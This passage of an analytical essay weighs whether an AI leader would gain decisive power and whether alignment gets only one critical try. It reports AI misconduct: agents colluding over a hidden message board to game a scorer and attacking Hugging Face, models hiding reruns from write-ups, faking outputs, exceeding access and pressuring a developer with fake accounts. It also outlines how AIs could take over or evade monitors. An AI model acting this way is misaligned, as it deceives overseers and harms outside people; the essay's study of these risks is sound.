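Barnett sorts the ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. A state that refuses inspections today can accept them next year, and voters can turn against companies that lobby for looser rules. But it is almost impossible to make people forget an efficient algorithm, or to recover a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first able to improve itself without help, so governments may not recognize the limit until they have passed it. Tracking chips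 now would cost much less than stopping AI, and would leave governments able to slow it later.

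## Would the leader gain decisive power?

Suppose every attempt at restraint fails, and one company or country builds powerful AI a few months before anyone else. It will dominate the others only if its AI is far better than theirs and it can turn that advantage into weapons, wealth or influence before they catch up. Putin and Trump take both conditions for granted in their slogans.

### What a six-month lead is worth

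If a follower takes the same path as the leader six months later, the time between them stays the same, but the gap in capability can grow because it depends on how far the leader gets in six months. If capability doubles every *D* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's AI 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower's.

How many times as capable the leader's AI is:

| Capability doubles every | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Two-year lead |
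|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 256 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 17 million |

"Times as capable" needs a unit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, use effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. They estimated that it had been growing about tenfold a year, and that a thousandfold increase had produced a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On this scale a 64-fold advantage is about six-tenths of a jump, and a 1.4-fold advantage is a twentieth. At the pace they measured, a six-month lead was worth roughly a factor of three, or a sixth of a jump. To be a whole jump ahead on a six-month lead, a company would have to double its effective compute every 18 days. (A jump above the human level might matter more than the earlier ones did, but nobody has seen one.)

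The advantage is also temporary. Six months later the follower has what the leader has now, and if the leader has stopped improving, the follower catches up. The leader therefore has to use its advantage while it lasts, for instance to stop the follower from finishing its own AI.

A lead of a few months could be decisive only if progress becomes much faster than it is now, so the claim that the leader would gain decisive power depends heavily on an intelligence explosion.

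### Whether the feedback is strong enough

AI that does research adds to the research workforce, which then improves the AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work.

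Which effect is stronger depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. In the simplest model, AI does all the research and nothing else limits progress. If *r* is 1, progress keeps a steady pace. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the one before, so the tenth takes about a third as long as the first. If *r* is 1.9, the tenth takes a twentieth as long. But if *r* is 0.8, progress keeps slowing, and the tenth doubling takes nearly five times as long as the first.

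Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If those values held and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI, who warn that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize".

Chips could be one of those other bottlenecks, since researchers need them for experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. They don't know whether experiments have to grow that way. Small experiments sometimes predict the results of large ones well, and AI might find ways to improve those predictions.

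Davidson and colleagues point out that AI could also improve the chips, and eventually make more of them. They distinguish three kinds of explosion:

| Kind | What AI improves | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who would probably hold power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and data | Months, to train a model | 50% | The United States, perhaps a single company |
| AI-technology | Also chip technology | Many months, to make new chips | 75% | The United States and its chip-making allies |
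| Full-stack | Also the number of chips | Years, to build factories | 90% | Many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

These rough guesses leave out regulation and war, but they weaken the case that the winner would take everything. Of the three explosions, the one most likely to concentrate power is the least likely to happen. The one that almost certainly would accelerate starts slowly and needs mines, power stations and factories in many countries. But the three could come in sequence. A rapid software explosion might shorten the delays in making chips, and whoever led one explosion would start the next with an advantage.

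### The time it takes to go round the loop

Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, but real AI systems improve in steps, because somebody has to design, train and test each new version before it can help with the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the length of a step the generation time and shows that it matters more than the size of the improvement. For capability to grow without limit by a fixed date, generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite time. Even a small fixed improvement at each step is then enough. Otherwise, capability stays finite at any given date, however quickly the improvements grow.

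Ord doubts that the time needed to develop each new generation of AI could keep shrinking indefinitely, as it would if each generation took half as long to design as the last. Training a leading model takes about three months. Engineers can revise the software around a model much faster, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

A minimum generation time limits how large an advantage in capability a lead can give. If each generation takes three months and is twice as capable as the last, a six-month lead is two generations, or a factor of four. To get the factor of 64, each generation would have to be eight times as capable as the last.

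Ord thinks one likely course is for growth to speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into a much faster but steady rate, and finally level off. But even if AI only made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. Ord also expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all contest more likely.

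The philosopher David Thorstad doubts even the faster growth. Rendall and colleagues list Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) among what may be the strongest sceptical arguments. Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are implausible, partly because good ideas become harder to find. The estimates of *r* are an attempt to measure that effect. They favour an explosion, but not by enough to rule out Thorstad's view, since Davidson and colleagues' estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

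### How much AI research AI can do

According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

Even with these figures, the work left to people limits the speed of research. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, a project would take 74 per cent as long, so research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90 per cent, research would be ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent it would be a hundred times as fast. AI also helps people with the rest of the work, so the real gain at 26 per cent is probably larger than 1.35 times. By this calculation, most of the acceleration would come when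 AI took over the last few tasks.

One of those tasks is having a new idea and making it work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a training method. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and after correcting for that, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent. Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

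Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. People therefore had to check everything, which is slow. Newer models that had probably seen the human invention in training still couldn't fully match it, so thinking of it was not the only difficulty.

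The test covered one invention, on a budget of thousands of dollars, and both models now have successors. A company can also run thousands of attempts and keep the few that succeed. Still, other tests support the same conclusion, including the two case studies in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models in its title and four others all fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

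Chan and colleagues think that AI hasn't yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion but is probably getting close. If tentative extrapolations are right, by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that take people months. This forecast could be right even if the test results are too, because AI could be bad at original research today and good at it in two years. The claim about decisive power depends on what happens then.

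### From better AI to stronger armies

Even a large lead in AI would give the leader decisive power only if it produced a large lead in other technology, such as weapons. Aschenbrenner's example was the Gulf War, which the coalition won with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. For a six-month lead to be worth 20 years of ordinary progress, technology would have to advance forty times as fast as usual. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect about a quarter of that pace, or ten times the usual rate, once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if AI never speeds up its own improvement.

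*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticises an assumption that people who want to race seem to make, that some level of AI would let its owner dominate anyone whose AI is even slightly weaker. An AI that could overwhelm a country using today's systems might have no such advantage over a country only slightly behind. If AI came in numbered levels, a country that wanted to dominate its rivals might need to be at level 30 while they were at level 15, and reaching level 30 first wouldn't help much if they were at level 29.

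They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who looked at earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that anyone could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, an army's strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to mass-produce them soon.

In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) attributes this to America being better at spreading machine tools and mechanical skills through its whole economy. A century later, Japan did well in electronics but didn't overtake the United States, which used computers more widely. If AI follows this pattern, the country with the most firms, engineers and officials who can use AI will gain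 the most, whether or not it built the best model.

Ding's cases took decades, and they involved technologies that people had to learn to operate. An AI that can do a whole job might spread faster, because a company can copy it and doesn't have to train anybody. The need to build factories could still slow it down. But a few cases from two centuries are too little evidence that the pattern will hold for a technology that does its own engineering.

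### Nuclear weapons

A country with nuclear weapons can threaten a stronger enemy with terrible damage, as long as some of the weapons would survive an attack. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't end nuclear powers' vulnerability to one another, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, published by RAND, 2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon expects countermeasures to protect submarines and mobile launchers and to defeat missile defences, and thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures.

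An attack meant to disarm a nuclear rival has to be almost perfect. Suppose that the rival has 100 launchers and that each attack on a launcher succeeds or fails independently. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all of them, the attacker needs each attack to work 99.9 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it would probably miss at least one, which could be a submarine carrying dozens of warheads. The attacker also couldn't rehearse against the real target or undo a failure, so it would have only one chance to get it right, with its own cities at stake.

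The best reply is that the attacks might not be independent. All the launchers depend on orders, so an AI that broke into the command network might disable many of them at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that autonomous weapons could also destroy command centres very quickly. A frightened government can protect itself by keeping its weapons off computer networks, or by letting a machine retaliate if its leaders are dead. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automatic retaliation, which makes an accidental war more likely. Even if Fearon is right, a government that wrongly believes it is about to lose its weapons may use them first.

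Secure nuclear weapons deter an invasion, but they can't stop a rival from becoming much richer or better at espionage. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of warheads when it collapsed. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a leader might dominate them but not its nuclear rivals, which would give it enormous power but not a decisive strategic advantage.

Cyberattack may be the quickest way to turn an AI lead into power, because it doesn't need factories. Chan and colleagues cite it as one area where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. They also note that defence in a mainly digital field can move as fast as attack. The leader would gain most in the weeks before its rivals repaired their systems.

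Fearon expects AGI to make weapons of mass destruction available to more people and to help enemies undermine a society's cohesion. Both would make the world more dangerous, but also harder for one country to control.

### Theft, imitation and the present gap

A follower doesn't have to repeat all the leader's work. It can steal the finished model, or use distillation, which means training its own model on answers from the leader's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and a few months of work is very unlikely to get them to four or five.

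Theft could remove most of a lead. If capability doubles every month, a rival six months behind faces a 64-fold gap, but stealing a month-old model would reduce the gap to twofold. The rival would still need chips to run the model. With a tenth as many chips as the leader, it could run a tenth as many artificial researchers, and the leader may start to pull away again. A lead in chips is harder to steal than a lead in algorithms, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, as Davidson and colleagues point out.

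In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. At the tenfold yearly growth that Davidson and colleagues measured, a four-month gap amounts to a factor of about two, which is too small a lead for anyone to dominate China. The true gap may be wider, because companies use their strongest systems internally before they release them. Outsiders can't see how far ahead those systems are, so governments could misjudge the gap in either direction.

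Rivals could also attack the leader's data centres or sabotage its work if they thought it was about to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these obstacles are too uncertain to rule out domination, but enough to lower the expected value of winning. They illustrate this with a simple game between two countries. If neither races, each scores 3. Supporters of racing assume that a country racing alone scores 4, so it does better by racing even if its rival holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower that 4 to 3, so the country no longer gains anything by racing alone. If the rival does race, holding back scores 0 and racing scores 1, so a country that fears its rival will race still has a reason to do the same. Only the order of the scores matters, and someone who thought domination likely would keep the 4.

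### Who would hold the power

The leader could be a state, a company or the AI itself, and an advantage that is decisive for one may be useless to another. A company with the best AI still depends on a government for electricity and the legal right to operate, and that government could take it over. But a company that was very far ahead might not have to obey the government. Davidson and colleagues worry that the company's leaders could use AI to carry out a coup. A president could do the same. In these cases, somebody could gain decisive power within a country without that country gaining decisive power over others.

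None of these people would hold the power if they lost control of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the fastest route to a big lead is also the one most likely to end that way, because an intelligence explosion leaves people little time to test each system before it builds the next. A misaligned AI could also corrupt its successors. Suppose that a slow path gives a country a 10 per cent chance of getting far ahead and a 90 per cent chance of keeping control if it does. Its chance of holding decisive power is then 9 per cent. If a fast path raises the chance of getting far ahead to 60 per cent but lowers the chance of keeping control to 50 per cent, the country's chance rises to 30 per cent. The chance that an AI holds the power rises much more, from 1 to 30 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

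Many of the limits on a state would apply differently to an AI. An AI might not need to defeat any army if people in several countries had already put copies of it in charge of important systems. A nuclear threat would not deter an AI that had no cities to lose. Ding's history is not reassuring about AI either, because the wide diffusion that prevents one country from dominating also gives a misaligned AI more places from which to act.

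### What would change the estimate

Several things that researchers and governments can observe should change a reader's mind about whether a leader would gain decisive power:

| What to watch | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Original research | AI invents training methods as good as the best human ones | Newer models still fail without human help |
| Generation time | Companies train leading models in weeks or days | Training still takes about three months |
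| Experiments | Small ones reliably predict large results | Only experiments near full size are informative |
| The gap | Followers fall further behind in capability | Followers stay a few months behind despite faster progress |
| Security | Companies can keep out state spies | Rivals keep stealing or distilling models |
| Production | Robots build factories and weapons quickly | New designs wait years for manufacturing |
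| Nuclear forces | AI makes submarines easy to find | Countermeasures stay cheap and effective |

Rapid growth alone would be weaker evidence of a runaway explosion than it looks. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. This pattern fits growth that keeps accelerating without ever running away, though many people would take it as the start of a runaway explosion. Measurements over a limited period can't distinguish the two without strong assumptions about what comes next. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times. A fall from three months to three weeks would be a much clearer warning, since a follower three months behind would then be four generations behind instead of one.

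## Is there only one chance?

If an AI gained decisive power, people might be unable to correct it. Yudkowsky concludes that alignment must work before then, on the first critical try. But people safely take irreversible chances every day, so having only one try doesn't by itself mean that humanity is in danger.

### What makes a try critical

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrated this point in 2024 with a bottle of water. Taking a sip is a critical try, because if the water were poisoned, the drinker would die and couldn't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about it, because the water is almost certainly safe. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, usually by learning what they need in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones.

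A critical try with AI is therefore worrying only if it is fairly likely to fail and people can't learn enough from safer systems to prevent the failure. Yudkowsky argues that both are true. Someone could reject either claim and still agree that humanity would get no second attempt.

The word "first" can also mislead, because fairly general AI systems already exist and developers have been trying to align them for years. The first critical try might come with the fiftieth such system, if that were the first one strong enough to take over. People might not notice it, because nothing unusual would happen if the AI could seize power but didn't want to. The next, more powerful system would then be another critical try.

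### Four ways AIs could take over

Carlsmith places the critical try at the point when AIs could disempower humanity if they tried. Before then, AI's weakness protects people, but afterwards they depend on its motives. AIs could reach this point in four ways, and some are easier to prevent than others:

| Who could overpower people | What would help | How avoidable it is, according to Carlsmith |
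|---|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | Keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system | Avoidable, and worth working to avoid |
| Several AIs acting together by agreement | Relying less on AIs to guard other AIs, and blocking secret communication | Harder, though people could at least delay it |
| Many AIs seeking power at about the same time, without any agreement | Blocking communication would not be enough | Hardest |
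| Many AIs seeking power over a longer period, without any agreement | Noticing each failure and regaining control before the next | Easier than if they all act at about the same time |

Suppose one company's AI is the best hacker in the world. If banks, armies and hospitals have defences built with AI that is nearly as good, that company's AI can do a lot of damage but can't take over. This protection fails if one system gets far ahead of the others. Anything that keeps rival systems close in ability, such as the theft of models or a minimum time for training them, makes it less likely that a single AI could overpower everyone.

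But if only AIs can hold back other AIs, then the AIs together hold most of the power, and they might agree to use it. Carlsmith suggests leaving some of the guarding to people, to ordinary software that people can check, and to AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own. He also thinks researchers have neglected how to stop AIs from coordinating. He expects this to work better for systems slightly above human level than for ones far above it.

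AIs could also act at the same time without communicating. A war or a breakdown of public order might give thousands of them the same opportunity, or one AI's open rebellion might convince others to join in. People have a better chance if the attempts come months apart. If one AI escaped onto servers in one country and another tried the same elsewhere half a year later, people could by then have dealt with the first escape and closed the gap that made it possible.

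"One chance" best describes the danger of a single AI that can take over alone, which Carlsmith thinks is the danger people have the best prospect of avoiding. The phrase fits poorly if failures are spread over years, because people would then get many chances to recover.

### What people can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list of lethalities in 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano expects people to learn a lot, because researchers can build small models of alignment failures and see which remedies work. They can also study deception, which Yudkowsky expects to hide many other problems, in advance.

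Christiano doubts that dangerous abilities will arrive without warning, because developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things. A system that hid its abilities would score badly, so training would favour systems that didn't. People should therefore see slightly weaker versions of a dangerous ability first. He also expects AI to be useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up work on alignment.

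He is less optimistic about companies. An engineer whose bridges fall down has to find out why, but a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to solve the problem before it is too late. Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student, was more hopeful because he thought nobody could sell an AI-run power grid that kept doing dangerous things. They may both be right, but about different faults. Customers will complain if an AI cuts off their electricity, but they have no reason to complain about an AI that behaves perfectly while it waits for a better opportunity to do harm.

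Marks also objected that talk of a first critical try played down the value of trial and error on less dangerous systems. He thought AIs might try to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give researchers some practice at catching them.

In 2026, Yudkowsky's defenders answered in the comments under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that both objections apply to a stronger claim than his, which is only that people won't learn enough. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research, replied that the disagreement is then about how many lessons will transfer to dangerous systems. Christiano and Marks think many will, and Yudkowsky thinks too few will.

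Greenblatt also thinks several events could count as the first critical try: people handing most safety research over to AIs, the AIs becoming able to take over if they all conspired, or the AIs later building a superintelligence of their own. Greenblatt expects most of the difficulty to be in handing the research to AIs that will do it well. If so, the most important test would involve systems much closer to the ones people can study now than a superintelligence would be.

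### Several chances and a learning rate

Marks restated his view in the same discussion that each level of ability brings some chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs beforehand can change that chance substantially. This preparation includes alignment research, making society harder to attack, and getting as much useful work as possible out of weaker AIs. The dangerous rounds end either in catastrophe or when people have AIs that they can trust to handle the rest.

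Suppose there are five generations of AI, each with a 5 per cent risk of causing a failure that nobody can undo. The chance that humanity gets through all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. If people learn enough from each generation to halve the risk of the next, the five risks are 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63 and 0.31 per cent, and the chance of getting through rises to about 91 per cent.

The difference is much larger over twenty generations:

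| How the risk changes after each generation | Chance of surviving five | Chance of surviving twenty |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 5% | 77% | 36% |
| It falls by a tenth | 81% | 64% |
| It halves | 91% | 90% |

These figures are invented. The risk could also rise with each generation, because each is more capable than the last. If it doubled each time, from 5 per cent in the first generation to 80 per cent in the fifth, the chance of surviving all five would be about 8 per cent. Learning therefore has to outweigh the growing danger as well as correct old mistakes.

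When people learn fast, the first critical try matters most. In the halving example, the first generation accounts for more than half of the total risk, compared with less than a quarter if the risk stays at 5 per cent. So even someone who expects several critical tries has good reason to be especially careful with the first.

People learn surprisingly little about how risky a critical try was from surviving it. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the risk is 1 per cent or 5 per cent a generation. After five safe generations, they should still give the lower figure only a 55 per cent chance, because surviving that long was likely in both cases. People therefore have to learn mostly from experiments and from failures they survive.

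### The Hugging Face incident as a warning shot

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Greenblatt (2026) summarised METR and Redwood Research's investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had placed in separate computing environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and about 700 agents joined it. Their most common reason was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

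This was a serious failure that people survived. Carlsmith advises stopping AIs from communicating secretly, but these agents found a way to communicate even though they were supposed to be separate. Some deliberately ended their own attempts at the task to gather information for the others. This didn't bring them close to being able to take over, but it shows that a rule against coordination is not enough without working barriers.

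Other details support Marks's expectation that clumsy deception will come first. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents faked the output of a command, but every fake the investigators saw was an easily noticed test. The investigators also read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents mainly wanted a good score and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. This matters because an AI that cheats for a better score may stop once it has the score, whereas an AI that wants power has a reason to hide until it can win.

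A more capable system might conceal its reasoning or make fewer mistakes, so people might not get such a readable warning from it. They also have to act on the warnings they do get. According to an OpenAI presentation that Greenblatt cites, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies, so it can't show how well the company has learned from the incident.

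According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in more depth. Investigators, ideally independent of the company, would try to establish what motives led to the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. If companies fix only the flaw an agent exploited, the next model may exploit a different one for the same reason.

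Even finding the failures can be difficult. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January. The first scan had missed it, and staff found it only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, somebody had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. The incidents are therefore better evidence that warnings can go unnoticed for months than that Claude had bad motives.

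People can also understand a danger and still fail to remove it. A commenter under *Irretrievability* gives the example of Chernobyl. At least two people had worked out in classified reports how that type of reactor could explode, but the authorities thought the technical solution was too expensive for such a risk. Instead, they told operators to avoid the dangerous conditions, but the control system didn't display the figure operators needed to do this.

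A failed takeover attempt would be a much stronger warning. The AI would also face a critical try, since people might shut it down if it acted too early. This gives a cautious AI a reason to wait, so the AIs that people catch may be the reckless ones. Another commenter doubts that even a failed takeover would lead to lasting protection against the next one. Christiano is optimistic about research, but he thinks there may be no "fire alarm" that convinces everybody of the danger.

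### Do the lessons carry over?

Companies already assume that what they learn from one generation of models applies partly to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models probably did not have severe hidden misalignment, partly because its earlier models hadn't shown any. The report lists limitations, including that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as it gets larger, and that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

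A blog post on the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In METR's October review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

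If METR is right, the lack of a catastrophe so far is little evidence that alignment works, because AI systems have been too weak to cause one. Developers have learned from these weak systems, but they haven't yet passed a critical try, where a failure could not be undone.

Tests on stronger systems may not settle the matter either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos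 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models might have been better trained, or they might have realised they were being tested.

Suppose an old model misbehaves in 20 per cent of tests and can't recognise any of them, while a new model misbehaves in only 2 per cent. If the new model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, it must misbehave in 20 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognise. Its score is ten times better, but it is no safer when it treats a situation as real.

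The best evidence that alignment can transfer comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), in which Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in different ways. One model learned to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and it almost never misbehaved when the researchers put it in fictional dilemmas of its own. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. But when the researchers trained a model directly on cases like the fictional dilemmas, it did better on those dilemmas but not in separate audits. It seems to have learned how to behave in one sort of situation, while the model trained to give advice had learned something more general.

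In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over well, since Lindsey was describing only what often happens.

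Neither finding measures the kind of transfer that matters most to Yudkowsky's argument. Kutasov and colleagues got a lesson to carry over from one situation to another in a model that couldn't overpower anyone. In a critical try, the lesson would have to carry over to a more capable system that could. Success at the easier task is encouraging, and failure at it would be a very bad sign, but researchers can't safely run the harder experiment.

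In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) fears that people will not learn the answers in time. He puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. That is well below MIRI's figure, but someone can think the answers will come too late without expecting disaster. If nobody can tell whether a model is well behaved or only behaves well when it recognises a test, its developers may find out only after they have trusted it with real power.

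Researchers could narrow this gap without waiting for a dangerous system. They could train a flaw into one model, develop a way to detect it, and check whether the method still works on a model several generations newer. If detection got worse with each generation, that would support Yudkowsky. If it stayed reliable even when the newer model was trying to hide the flaw, Christiano's and Marks's position would look much stronger.

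### Could safety work make the failure worse?

Philosophers have also questioned whether it is good to prevent small failures. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from eventually falling, so the friend should refuse, because a broken ankle now is better than a fatal fall later.

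They apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

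It follows that people shouldn't work on AI safety. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle about which premise to give up. They don't object to every safety measure. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't help anyone build a more dangerous one.

Most people would reject the first premise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve. AI could help to build the defences, but its power to harm would grow along with its power to protect, and even a brief period in which its power to harm was greater could be catastrophic. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will ever reach zero, but they don't make failure certain. If the risk halves with each generation, as in the earlier example, the chance of surviving never falls below about 90 per cent.

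But the risk has to fall fast enough. If it started at 5 per cent and then fell to a half of that, a third of that, a quarter of that and so on, failure would be certain in the end, because these risks add up without limit. It would take a very long time, since the chance of surviving a thousand generations would still be about 69 per cent.

The third premise also considers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a case in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and the police can save only the village. If they save it, the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town, but they should obviously save it anyway. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that AI is less predictable. If losing the village would have made the town improve its defences, the choice would be harder.

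Someone might defend safety work by arguing that a larger failure teaches more. A climber who slips from four feet may carry on as before, while one who breaks an ankle changes her methods. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This treats the climbs as separate, which they aren't if the climber learns. Cappelen and colleagues concede that they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks one bad failure would end dangerous AI development for good.

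Cappelen and colleagues' argument works best against measures that hide a problem without fixing it. A company that trains its model to pass one particular test is much like a climber using chalk. The visible failures stop, and the company feels free to build a more powerful model, though nobody has found out why the first one misbehaved. Other measures are more like handles fixed to the rock, which they discuss as a harder case for their view. Handles make a fall less likely, and the climber can also grab one on the way down. Similarly, a monitor that records what agents do can stop an attack, limit the damage from one that succeeds and show researchers how it began.

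### Losing control without a failure

People could also lose control permanently without any system malfunctioning. One way is lock-in, where an arrangement becomes so secure that nobody can change it. Aschenbrenner fears a dictator with a robotic army that never disobeys. The army's AI could be perfectly aligned with the dictator, which would be part of the problem, because it would carry out orders that human soldiers might have refused. Better tests of whether AI obeys its owner would not prevent this.

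Another way is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI takes over the work that gave it to them. A finance ministry might let an AI draft the budget while its economists check every line. After a few years, a second AI does most of the checking because the drafts have become too complicated. The economists retire and the ministry doesn't replace them. The ministry could have gone back to the old method in the first year with a few late nights of work, but by the twentieth it would have to train a new generation of economists while the country waited for a budget.

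The same thing could happen to a whole society. Governments pay attention to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI supplied most of the labour, income and military strength, governments would have less reason to listen. A country that tried to reverse course might fall behind others that didn't, so each would have a reason to continue even if most of its people regretted where it was heading.

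No AI has to seek power for this to happen, so it lies outside Carlsmith's four cases. Even if every model passed its safety tests and every decision to use one was sensible on its own, the result could be as hard to undo as a takeover. People would have had thousands of chances to change course, but each time, stopping would have meant an immediate loss for a benefit that seemed remote.

An organisation can find out whether it still has such a chance by trying to work without AI for a day, much as hospitals test their emergency generators. If the finance ministry can't produce a simple budget by itself, it will learn this while some of its economists can still teach the others.

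## Does racing make AI less safe?

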